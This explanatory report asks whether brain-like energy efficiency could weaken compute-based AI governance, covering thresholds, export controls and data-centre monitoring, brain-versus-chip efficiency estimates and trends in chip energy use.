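# Would brain-like energy efficiency undermine compute-based AI governance?

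## What does compute-based AI governance rely on, and where does energy come in?

Compute-based governance means regulating and monitoring artificial intelligence through the physical resources it uses: specialised chips, the data centres that house them, and the calculations the chips perform. "Compute" is short for computing power. The approach developed in the early 2020s, when the most capable AI models also took the most compute to build. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for it at length.

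Compute-based AI governance relies on the assumption that capable AI will continue to need many chips and a lot of electricity. This is true of current technology but could change. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb. If AI's power use fell much of the way toward that figure, a developer might be able to do in an ordinary office building what now takes an industrial site with its own substation, and some controls would stop working. Which controls failed would depend on whether AI used less energy per calculation or needed fewer calculations.

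### Operations, watts and joules

Today's leading AI models are very large collections of numbers, and building or using one means doing arithmetic with them. Each elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, is called an operation. Most of these operations use floating-point numbers, a computer's version of scientific notation, so they are usually counted in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. FLOP measures the total amount of calculation, while FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures its speed.

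Developers build a model by training it, which means running vast amounts of data through it and adjusting its numbers until its predictions improve. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that training a recent frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) takes around 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, it would take them about 400 million years to do that many.

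Inference means running the finished model. A chatbot reply takes on the order of 10^14 operations, so one training run takes about as many operations as a trillion replies. But popular models produce a great many replies, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference already took up most of the world's AI compute. Developers also use several times as much compute on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run.

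Energy is measured in joules. Power, the rate at which a device uses energy, is measured in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. A watt-hour, the unit on electricity bills, is 3,600 joules. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot needs about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds.

Energy efficiency is the number of operations a machine performs per joule, or equivalently, operations per second per watt. The usual yardstick is the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives its rated speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and Epoch AI lists its maximum power as 700 watts, which works out to about 2.8 trillion operations per joule. Analysts also measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. By the method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a Google chip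 that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

These figures come from a specification sheet, and working systems fall well short of them. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. When Sastry and colleagues estimated the cost of a training run, they assumed that the chips reach 30% of their rated speed. The chips also use less than half of an AI data centre's electricity. The rest goes to cooling, networking and other equipment.

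### The instruments

Some of the following controls are in force somewhere, and others exist only as proposals.

- A training threshold attaches legal duties to any model whose training took more than a set number of operations. An early American version, in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, set the line at 10^26 and required developers above it to notify the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
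- Export controls bar or license the sale of advanced chips, and of the machines that make them, to particular countries. The United States has restricted AI chips bound for China since October 2022, and has both tightened and loosened the rules since then.
- Chip tracking would record who holds each AI chip and where. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry for the purpose.
- Data-centre monitoring looks for the places where large numbers of chips work together. A government can oblige owners to report such sites, and outsiders can search for them in satellite images and building permits. Epoch AI's own search, described in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, had by September 2026 covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.
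- Customer checks oblige cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing over the internet, to verify who their large customers are and to report very large jobs. Most AI developers rent their chips, so a buyer whom export controls shut out could otherwise use the same chips from abroad.
- International caps would have states agree on a ceiling for the compute in any one training run or cluster of chips. Possible means of enforcement include chips that communicate at full speed only with a fixed number of approved neighbours, and chips that begin a large job only after several parties have signed for it cryptographically. Sastry and colleagues call such mechanisms highly speculative.

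### Why regulators would choose compute

The inputs to AI are compute, data, algorithms (the procedures for learning from the data) and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because of four properties.

The first is detectability. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips in close communication, and these need buildings, cooling plant and a heavy-duty grid connection. The paper gives the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which draws more than 25 megawatts (25 million watts), excluding networking, storage and cooling. Such a cluster is hard to build in secret, though an owner might put it underground or inside another industrial facility. Knowing a data centre's location has limited value, because most large data centres do ordinary computing and a satellite photograph doesn't show which programs are running inside.

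Compute is excludable because chips are physical objects. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and while it is running one job it cannot run another. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone with a copy can make more at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips, and each type has a known speed, memory and communication bandwidth. Nobody has a comparable measure of a research team's talent. A regulator can also rank models by the number of operations used to train them, although Sastry and colleagues describe this as only a rough proxy for what a model can do.

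The last property is a concentrated supply chain. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can make, and three companies produce most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Chip design has more competitors. Nvidia accounted for about two thirds of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, with Google and Amazon well behind, but all three rely on TSMC. The main exception is Huawei, whose Ascend chips made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025 and come from a separate supply chain that developed under American export controls.

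According to the paper, these properties let a government see who is building what, direct computing toward some projects and away from others, and enforce rules. All three work better on the development of models than on their use. Running a single copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen chips, and a thief can run a stolen copy anywhere. Sastry and colleagues therefore want controls that apply before the model exists, while the developer still needs a large installation.

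Energy matters mainly to the first of the four properties, detectability, because energy-efficient chips don't need the substations and cooling towers that make data centers easy to find. Efficient chips are as easy to restrict and count as inefficient ones, and the supply chain stays concentrated as long as they need the same factories.

Sastry and colleagues also say that compute-based governance works best when reaching a given capability takes a large amount of compute, each unit of compute is expensive, and using a lot of it requires a large data centre. The first condition has never held for some specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, less than a thousandth of the 10^26 in the 2023 order. All three conditions held for general-purpose models in 2024, but Sastry and colleagues thought that long-run trends were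 slowly weakening each of them. Better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations every year, a dollar buys more operations, and engineers are learning to split one training run among several smaller sites.

The authors do not conclude that compute governance is bound to fail. As long as more compute keeps producing better models, they expect a small number of rich developers to stay ahead and remain visible. This argument supports rules aimed at the most advanced models at any given time, but it gives much less support to rules meant to keep a particular dangerous capability from becoming widely available.

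None of the conditions refers to energy by name, and energy affects them to different degrees. It doesn't affect the first, which concerns only the number of operations. Its effect on the second is modest because, as Ostrovsky notes, electricity costs little compared with hardware. If a chip used a tenth of the power but sold for the same price, a developer would still pay most of the original bill. Energy matters most to the third condition, because much of what makes an AI data centre large and conspicuous is the equipment that brings electricity in and takes heat out.

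### Energy, operations and chips

A simple identity ties these quantities together:

**energy for a capability = operations needed × joules per operation**

The number of operations depends on the learning method, the data and the size of the model. The energy per operation depends on the hardware, how fully it is used, and the cooling and other equipment around it. A claim that an AI system is "ten times more efficient" can refer to either factor. The electricity saving is the same in both cases, which is one reason people confuse them.

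A rough example shows why a regulator should care about the difference. If a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100s running at 30% of their rated speed, the run takes just under three weeks. In estimating the world total, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to account for everything else in the building. By that method, the site draws about 175 megawatts, and the run uses about 80 gigawatt-hours (a gigawatt-hour is a billion watt-hours). That is roughly 3 trillionths of a joule per operation, about eight times the figure on the specification sheet.

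Now change one thing at a time by a factor of ten, and keep the length of the run the same.

| Change | Operations in training | Power of the site | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 175 MW | 100,000 |
| A tenth of the joules per operation, chips no faster | 10^26 | 17.5 MW | 100,000 |
| A tenth of the operations needed | 10^25 | 17.5 MW | 10,000 |
| Chips ten times faster, same joules per operation | 10^26 | 175 MW | 10,000 |

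A threshold counted in operations depends only on the first factor of the identity. If hardware uses less energy per operation, the developer still performs the same number of operations and has the same legal duties. A better learning method, however, lowers the count, so a model may fall below the threshold while remaining just as capable.

The example site's power demand falls from 175 megawatts to 17.5 whichever factor improves, and someone monitoring its power from outside could not tell which factor had improved. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) generally includes sites of roughly 100 megawatts or more at full build-out, with a lower cut-off outside the United States. After the reduction, the example site would no longer qualify under the general rule.

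Export controls and chip tracking depend on a third quantity, the number of operations each chip can perform. It determines how many chips a smuggler has to move, or how many a registry can safely lose track of. This quantity is not in the identity, and the last row of the table shows that it can change while energy use stays the same. In practice, all these quantities tend to change together, though at different rates. By the figures Epoch AI uses, an H100 performs about 3.2 times as many operations per second as its predecessor, the A100. Its maximum power is also higher, at 700 watts against 400, so it performs only about 1.8 times as many operations per joule.

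How customer checks and international caps fit into this scheme depends on the unit used to set them. A check or cap set in chip-hours depends on the speed of the chips, while one set in operations behaves like a training threshold.

All of these measures are complicated by the fact that operations can use more or less precise numbers, and halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed. The 2023 executive order also required owners to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, which is about 50,000 H100s for 8-bit operations and about 100,000 for 16-bit ones. Over the past decade developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and even 4-bit ones, so part of the recorded gain in operations per joule comes from less precise arithmetic. Epoch AI thinks that lowering precision further will bring little additional improvement.

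### The present footprint

In November 2026 the largest AI data centre by power was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that it can supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computing hardware, not counting cooling. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis is second at about 946 megawatts, but Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) ranks it as the largest known site by computing capacity, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The two rankings can differ because some chips perform more operations per joule than others. However, the difference in power between these two sites is well within the error of the estimates, about a fifth of which are off by more than a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI calculates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30,000 megawatts, close to the peak demand of New York State.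 That figure assumes that every chip runs at full power at the same time, so actual consumption was lower. The total has grown since, and the record for a single site has been doubling about every ten months.

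## How large is the energy gap between a brain and today's AI hardware?

The brain's power consumption is well established at 20 watts, and any chip's rating is on its specification sheet, but how much computation the brain does is uncertain. Serious estimates differ by a factor of ten thousand. Depending on which one is right, a current AI chip at its rated speed is anywhere from slightly more efficient than a brain to a few thousand times less efficient.

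### Where the 20 watts go

The brain makes up about 2% of a person's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, according to Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*. Almost all of that energy comes from glucose, which cells break down to make ATP, a molecule that powers most of their machinery.

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, use much of their ATP to pump charged atoms (ions) across their outer membranes. This maintains a small voltage that the neuron uses to signal. When a neuron fires, channels in the membrane open, ions rush through, and a brief electrical pulse called a spike travels down the cell's output fibre. At each synapse, the junction with another neuron, the spike releases a chemical that opens channels in the receiving cell. The pumps then use ATP to move the ions back.

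In grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and synapses, signalling uses about 70% of the energy. Jamadar and colleagues attribute 49% to transmission at synapses, 9% to spikes, and the rest to recycling the chemical messengers and moving calcium. Maintaining the resting voltage uses another 20%, and general housekeeping about 11%. White matter, which connects distant parts of the brain, uses only 18% of its energy for signalling.

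These shares are model estimates and have changed over time. An early energy budget for rat cortex attributed 47% of the energy to spikes. According to the review *Synapses*, that budget relied on measurements from the squid's giant nerve fibre, and spikes in vertebrate fibres later turned out to use less energy.

The energy the brain uses for upkeep is harder to estimate. In *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016) estimate that only about half of the brain's energy goes directly to information processing. To find out what uses the rest, they blocked one maintenance process at a time in slices of young rat brain and measured how far oxygen consumption fell. Rebuilding the two kinds of protein filament that form the cell's internal skeleton accounted for 25% and 22% of consumption, and making fats accounted for 18%. Young rats' brains are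 still growing, so the figures for adults may be lower. A chip uses no comparable energy for upkeep because it doesn't continually rebuild itself.

Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, separated the energy a neuron uses to compute, by combining its inputs, from the energy it uses to communicate the result to other neurons. They estimated that computation in the cortex used 0.2 watts and long-distance communication more than 20 times as much. The version they published in 2021 changed these figures to 0.1 watts and 35 times. In both versions, computation in this narrow sense uses about 1% of the brain's 20 watts.

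Chips also use far more energy moving numbers than calculating with them. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), while fetching them from memory takes about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times more. AI chips avoid much of this energy use by reusing each number many times after fetching it. That works well for the large, regular grids of numbers in today's AI models but badly for a network wired like a brain.

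### Counting a brain's operations

Any figure for the brain's "operations per second" depends on how much detail someone thinks matters, because a brain doesn't do floating-point arithmetic. When a spike reaches a synapse, it shifts the voltage of the receiving cell by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, what arrived just before, and the local chemistry. A programmer can imitate that shift with a single multiplication, or with thousands of operations to capture more of the chemistry.

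The usual estimate multiplies three numbers:

**operations per second = synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike at each synapse**

The best-known estimate of the brain's computing power is from Carlsmith (2020), *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, who consulted more than 30 experts. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so synapses receive a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second. Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100 operations for each spike a synapse receives, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Modelling whether each neuron fires gives the same range, at 100 to 1,000,000 operations per second for each of 10^11 neurons. Carlsmith expects learning to fit within the range too, but is much less sure.

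As a check, Carlsmith also scaled up from parts of the brain whose work computers can partly reproduce. Estimates based on the retina range from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s, depending on the model of the retina. Those based on image recognition in the visual cortex range from 10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s, using some inputs that Carlsmith calls "very made-up". Overall, Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match human performance, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 is less than 10%.

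Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough to match the brain's abilities, and a better program might need less. He thinks the idea of a number "equivalent" to the brain is ill-posed, like asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, considers 10^14 a very conservative upper bound for human-level AI. He suspects that the brain often uses many neurons where a programmer could use one simple unit. For example, the cortex contains clusters of about 100 closely connected neurons, and a program might do the job of a whole cluster without modelling the individual neurons.

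Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that expressing a brain's work in floating-point operations may be "a mismeasurement", because a neuron also processes information through its proteins, genes and internal chemistry, which simple models leave out. They would like a biological unit, the "bioflop", but don't define one. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, add that the brain's true efficiency may stay unknown until someone defines such a unit. If they are right, the ratios below have no firm meaning, and neither does any other claim about how many times more efficient a brain is.

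### The comparison at three estimates

A brain running on 20 watts performs 5×10^11 operations per joule at the low estimate of 10^13 operations per second. The middle estimate of 10^15 gives 5×10^13, and the high estimate of 10^17 gives 5×10^15.

An H100 running at its rated speed performs about 1.4×10^12 operations per joule with 16-bit numbers, which is half its 8-bit figure. The chip is therefore nearly 3 times more efficient than the brain at the low estimate, 36 times less efficient at the middle estimate, and 3,600 times less efficient at the high estimate.

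Newer chips change this only modestly at the same numerical precision. Nvidia rates its B200, from the generation after the H100, at about 2.25×10^15 16-bit operations per second on 1,000 watts, or 1.6 times as many per joule as the H100. The B200 does 4-bit arithmetic four times as fast as 16-bit, so comparing its 4-bit operations per joule with the H100's 16-bit figure would show a sixfold improvement, most of it from the lower precision. Nvidia's Rubin chips, new in 2026, do about as many 16-bit operations per joule as the B200, and their larger gains are in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.

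The fairest number format for comparing AI hardware with a brain isn't obvious. Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* (2022) cites measurements of about 5 bits for the average precision of a synapse. Using 8-bit arithmetic in the comparison would halve the brain's advantage in every case.

The H100 is less energy-efficient in a working data centre. Assuming, as in the earlier training example, that it runs at 30% of its rated speed and that total power use is 2.5 times the chip's own, it performs about 1.7×10^11 operations per joule.

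If the 1.5 million H100-equivalents at SpaceX's Colossus 2 run at 30% of their rated speed on 946 megawatts, the site performs about 5×10^11 16-bit operations per joule. The power figure includes networking and other computing equipment but not cooling, so the estimate slightly overstates the site's efficiency.

| Hardware (16-bit) | Operations per joule | Brain at 10^13 per second | Brain at 10^15 | Brain at 10^17 |
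|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, rated speed | 1.4×10^12 | chip 3 times better | brain 36 times better | brain 3,600 times better |
| B200, rated speed | 2.25×10^12 | chip 4.5 times better | brain 22 times better | brain 2,200 times better |
| H100 in a working data centre | 1.7×10^11 | brain 3 times better | brain 300 times better | brain 30,000 times better |
| Colossus 2, before cooling | 5×10^11 | about equal | brain 100 times better | brain 10,000 times better |

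The brain estimates need no correction for idle capacity, because they start from how often neurons actually fire. But the brain depends on a body to feed and cool it, and a resting body uses about 100 watts in total. If the chip's energy use includes the data centre's cooling, the brain's could reasonably include the rest of the body. That would cut the brain's efficiency advantage by a factor of five, from 300 times to 60 times in the middle case for a working H100.

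Operations per joule also leave out memory. At one byte per synapse, a network with 10^14 synapses would fill 100 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the network would take 1,250 of them, even though a single one is fast enough to do 10^15 operations per second. Cannell made the same point about the chips of 2021. About 1,000 of them could hold one brain-sized network and run about 1,000 copies of it at once, but each copy would still use far more energy than a brain because the chips would have to move so much data. A developer would therefore need a large installation to run even one copy, but not much more hardware to run 1,000.

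### Where "a million times more efficient" comes from

Popular figures for the brain's advantage are usually far higher than those in the table, and they differ from one another by many orders of magnitude because they compare different things.

| What is compared with the brain | Brain's apparent advantage |
|---|---|
| Power of the largest supercomputer | 2 million |
| Simple neurons on specialised chips, per spike at a synapse | 65,000 |
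| IBM's cat-scale simulation, scaled up to a human cortex in real time | 350 million |
| Detailed simulation of mouse cortex, scaled up to a human brain | 900 million |
| The same, corrected for running slowly | 27 trillion |

Chiel and colleagues correctly write that the brain uses over a million times less power than the world's largest supercomputer. In June 2026, the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers listed the top machine, a Chinese system, at 42.2 megawatts, about 2 million times the power of a brain. But this ratio compares only power use and leaves out how much work each does, so it would double if the owners built a second copy of the machine and counted both.

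The other figures come from simulations. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of a square millimetre of cortex, with 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, on four chips that keep memory next to each processor core. The simulation ran 22.7 times faster than real time, a record for this benchmark, and used about 12.6 joules per simulated second, while an entire human brain uses 20 joules per second.

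That is about 13 nanojoules per spike delivered to a synapse. If the brain's 20 watts support 10^14 such deliveries a second, each uses 0.0002 nanojoules, including upkeep, which makes the brain about 65,000 times more efficient. Carlsmith's range for the number of deliveries gives a ratio between 6,500 and 650,000. This is the fairest of the simulation figures because it counts the same event for the brain and the chips and uses measured energy for the chips.

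*AHaH Computing* starts from an IBM simulation of a billion neurons, which occupied 147,456 processors and drew about 2.9 megawatts while running slower than real time. Scaled up to a human cortex in real time, it would need more than 7 gigawatts. Stiefel and Coggan start from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to model mouse brain tissue in molecular detail. Simulating one second in 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts for over eight hours. Multiplying by 10,000 to reach the size of a human brain gives 2.7 gigawatts, which they compare with the 12 watts they allow for a brain. They then multiply by 30,000 because the simulation ran that much slower than life. (Their arithmetic seems to contain a slip. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives about 200 million, not the 900 million they report, so both of their ratios look about four times too high.)

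The results depend heavily on how much biological detail the programmers include. They reflect the resources needed to imitate one machine on another that is poorly suited to the task. Carlsmith points out that the same approach could also overstate the capacity of a man-made computer. For example, simulating a pocket calculator atom by atom would require a supercomputer to add two numbers.

Even a simulation at full human scale is weak evidence of how much power intelligence requires. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) reported a simulation with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, the top supercomputer on the TOP500 list. The simulation used 18,432 of the machine's 22,680 nodes, and their proportional share of its listed power would be about 34 megawatts. It sustained 24 million billion operations per second, only about 1% of what LineShine reaches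 on the standard benchmark. Much of the difficulty lay in accessing memory and sending huge numbers of tiny messages between nodes.

CerebroSim takes its broad wiring pattern from brain scans and fills in the individual connections at random. Its synapses never change, so it cannot learn. Feng and colleagues used it to compare activity patterns in healthy and epileptic brains, not to reproduce abilities such as conversation. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) use "emulation" only for a model that reproduces the causes of a brain's behaviour at a chosen level of detail. They say that the main obstacle to emulation is missing data about real brains, and that at mammalian scale the hardware runs short of memory and communication bandwidth before arithmetic capacity.

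In response to this criticism, Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but they think it would have to do the same amount of computation to be as intelligent. They offer little evidence for this beyond the complexity of neurons. Language models now do a great deal of skilled intellectual work without simulating a single cell, so it's hard to accept the energy needed for a cell-by-cell simulation as a minimum.

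### Energy for the same piece of work

Another approach compares how much energy a person and a model each use to produce the same result. This avoids the need to count a brain's operations.

If a person takes an hour to write a page, their brain uses 20 watt-hours in that time and their whole body uses about 100. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a short message, so it might use one or two to write a page. On these figures, the chatbot uses at most a tenth of the brain's energy and at most a fiftieth of the whole body's. The writer's laptop may well use more energy than either the brain or the chatbot.

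Training adds little to this if the model is widely used. An 80 gigawatt-hour training run spread over a trillion replies adds 0.08 watt-hours to each. The person also spent years learning to write, but that belongs in a comparison of how people and machines learn.

The result also depends on whether we count all the energy the brain uses during writing or only the extra energy that writing requires. Jamadar and colleagues report that concentrating on a task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5% over rest. If we count only that increase, an hour of writing uses about 1 watt-hour, and the person and the chatbot use roughly the same amount of energy.

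A chatbot can do well here despite inefficient hardware because it needs far fewer operations than a brain. At 10^15 operations per second, a brain performs about 4×10^18 in an hour, while a chatbot's reply takes around 10^14. Some of that difference must come from the other things a brain does while a person writes, such as seeing, hearing and keeping the body upright.

For harder work, either the brain or the AI can use less energy. A brain uses 160 watt-hours in eight hours of thinking about a problem. One H100, with its share of the building's power, uses that much in five and a half minutes. If a model solves the problem in a single short reply, it uses a few hundred times less energy than the brain. If a group of AI agents keeps ten H100s busy for a full day before finding the answer, they use about 2,600 times more. No comparison is possible for work that no model can do.

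### How close is the brain to the physical limit?

Physics sets a minimum energy for some kinds of computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature this is about 3×10^-21 joules.

Twenty watts would therefore be enough to erase about 7×10^21 bits a second. Carlsmith takes this as the most operations per second an ideal conventional computer could do on the brain's power, if each operation erased one bit. Real arithmetic circuits erase many more bits per operation, so with current multiplier designs the limit is about 10^19 operations a second. That is still about 350,000 times what an H100 could do with 20 watts.

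The limit also casts doubt on the largest simulation figures. Scaled up to a human brain, the Blue Brain simulation would need about 4×10^23 operations for each second of brain activity, well beyond what an ideal conventional computer could do on 20 watts. So either most of those operations are irrelevant to the brain's computation, or the brain computes in a way that conventional operations don't describe.

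Cannell argues that the practical limit is much closer than Landauer's formula suggests, and that the brain has nearly reached it. The bare Landauer minimum buys a switch that is wrong half the time. Reliable switching takes about one electronvolt per bit, over 50 times more, and noisy switching about a tenth of that. Cannell then estimates the least energy that a machine built like a brain could use:

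- For the wiring, Cannell treats a nerve fibre or a metal wire as a chain of segments about a nanometre long, each of which must spend roughly the energy of one bit to pass a signal on. Given the total length of the brain's wiring and about 10 bits per second along it, this comes to around 1 watt.
- For the synapses, Cannell treats each event as a multiplication of two analog quantities. Such quantities are noisy, and reaching the equivalent of 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 charged particles. Over the whole brain that comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt.

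The total is within about a factor of ten of what the brain uses. Cannell concludes that brains are about as efficient as a machine of their kind and size can be. This is also why they are slow, since a brain running a thousand times faster would need about 10 kilowatts and would overheat. Cannell also estimates that the graphics chips of 2021 were within a factor of 10 to 100 of their own practical limit. On this view, engineers might eventually match the brain's efficiency but would have little room to go beyond it with conventional electronics.

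The weakest step in Cannell's argument concerns wires. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, but a wire that carries a bit doesn't erase it at every nanometre along the way. The energy a chip wire uses depends on its capacitance and voltage, which engineers can change to some extent. Cannell's formula matches the energy that real chip wires use, but that could be a coincidence. Cannell accepts that light and superconductors can carry signals with much less energy, but argues that neither is practical over the tiny distances inside a chip.

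Other critics point to reversible computing, which avoids erasing information and so is not bound by Landauer's limit. Carlsmith notes that in theory a computer could do arbitrarily complex work with very few erasures. But nobody has built a useful machine this way, and Stiefel and Coggan doubt that one could run fast enough. The post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* finds this objection unconvincing because it relies on such exotic technology.

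Levy and Calvert calculated that a neuron spends about 10^8 times more energy on computation than the physical minimum for the information it produces, which seems to contradict Cannell's conclusion. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of minimum, since Levy and Calvert compare the neuron with the best conceivable device, while Cannell compares it with a noisy analog device that has to reach a given precision. If the brain could do the same job with less precise synapses, there would be more room for improvement than Cannell allows.

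Cannell's argument is also about hardware, so it leaves open whether the brain's methods are the best ones. A machine that reached the same answers with a hundredth of the synaptic events could use far less energy without breaking any physical limit. Carlsmith gives some reasons to think this is possible. Neurons are noisy and partly redundant, and evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch.

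A machine could be cheap to run without matching the brain's efficiency. One that was a thousand times less efficient would draw 20 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $2 an hour.

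## How fast are conventional chips closing the gap, and where might they stop?

The number of operations leading AI chips perform per joule has grown about 40% a year, doubling roughly every two years. If that continued, a 36-fold gap between chip and brain would close in about 11 years and a 3,600-fold gap in about 24. However, much of the recent gain has come from using less precise arithmetic, and precision cannot fall much further. One detailed estimate puts the ceiling for ordinary silicon at about 200 times the efficiency of an H100.

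### The measured trend

The 40% figure comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which covers leading chips doing 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gave roughly the same rate in late 2026.

Other researchers find somewhat faster progress. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, found that the energy per 16-bit operation fell by 31% a year between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and its B200 of 2024, so operations per joule rose by 45% a year. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, took the fastest Nvidia data-centre chip of each year from 2007 to 2025 and found that efficiency rose by 55% a year. They also find faster growth in speed than Epoch AI does, because they leave out less widely used chips and because they put ordinary and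 specialised arithmetic circuits in one series, which counts the jump from one to the other as progress. The same choices probably explain their higher estimate for efficiency.

All these studies use figures from specification sheets. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that a chip can hold its advertised top speed only briefly, and that its rated power is typically about two thirds of the most it can draw. These figures therefore make chips look more efficient than they are, but they distort the trend in efficiency less.

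The averages also don't show that efficiency gains have slowed. According to Zheng and colleagues, a trillion 16-bit operations took 14.14 joules on the P100, 1.28 on the A100 of 2020 and 0.44 on the B200. Efficiency therefore rose 11-fold in the four years before the A100 and about threefold, or 31% a year, in the four years after it.

### The chips of 2025 and 2026

The slowdown is sharper in the newest chips. The table below combines Nvidia's power ratings and low-precision speeds for its Blackwell chips, 16-bit speeds listed by Epoch AI, and Nvidia's specifications for Rubin. Rubin appears twice because its power rating is uncertain. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives an original figure of 1,800 watts and a new one of 2,300, from an unofficial source.

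| Chip | Maximum power | 16-bit operations per joule | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 700 W | 1.4×10^12 | 2.8×10^12 | no 4-bit circuits |
| Blackwell (2024) | 1,200 W | 2.1×10^12 | 4.2×10^12 | 8.3×10^12 |
| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 1,400 W | 1.8×10^12 | 3.6×10^12 | 1.1×10^13 |
| Rubin (2026), original rating | 1,800 W | 2.2×10^12 | 9.7×10^12 | 1.9×10^13 |
| Rubin (2026), reported rating | 2,300 W | 1.7×10^12 | 7.6×10^12 | 1.5×10^13 |

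If efficiency had kept improving at the old rate of 40% a year, it would have risen 3.8-fold in the four years from the H100 to Rubin. In 16-bit arithmetic it rose only 1.2- to 1.6-fold, or 5% to 12% a year. A small Meta chip from 2024 had already reached 2.1×10^12 operations per joule, about the same as Rubin. In 8-bit arithmetic the gain was 2.7- to 3.4-fold, or 28% to 36% a year. The gain exceeds 40% a year only if we compare Rubin's 4-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed.

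Part of the 16-bit stall is deliberate. Chip designers have a limited area of silicon and give more of it to the formats that AI developers now prefer. Blackwell Ultra has the same number of transistors as Blackwell and does 50% more 4-bit operations, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025) reports that Nvidia reduced 8-bit integer performance to achieve this. Technical progress therefore looks slower than it is in the 16-bit figures and faster in the 4-bit ones. The 8-bit comparison is probably the best single guide, because both the H100 and Rubin have circuits built for that format.

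Manufacturers also trade efficiency for speed. Running a chip faster usually requires a higher voltage, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. Buyers accept this because electricity costs much less than the hardware. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the 2023 price of an H100 at about $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. An owner who cared more about power than speed could run the same chips more slowly and get more operations from each joule.

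### Where the gains came from

For most of the history of computing, efficiency improved because transistors shrank. A smaller transistor holds less electric charge, so switching it takes less energy. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. The efficiency of graphics chips doing 32-bit arithmetic also doubled about every 2.7 years, or 29% a year. That series uses the same number format throughout, so it is a rough guide to what better manufacturing and design can do without cutting precision.

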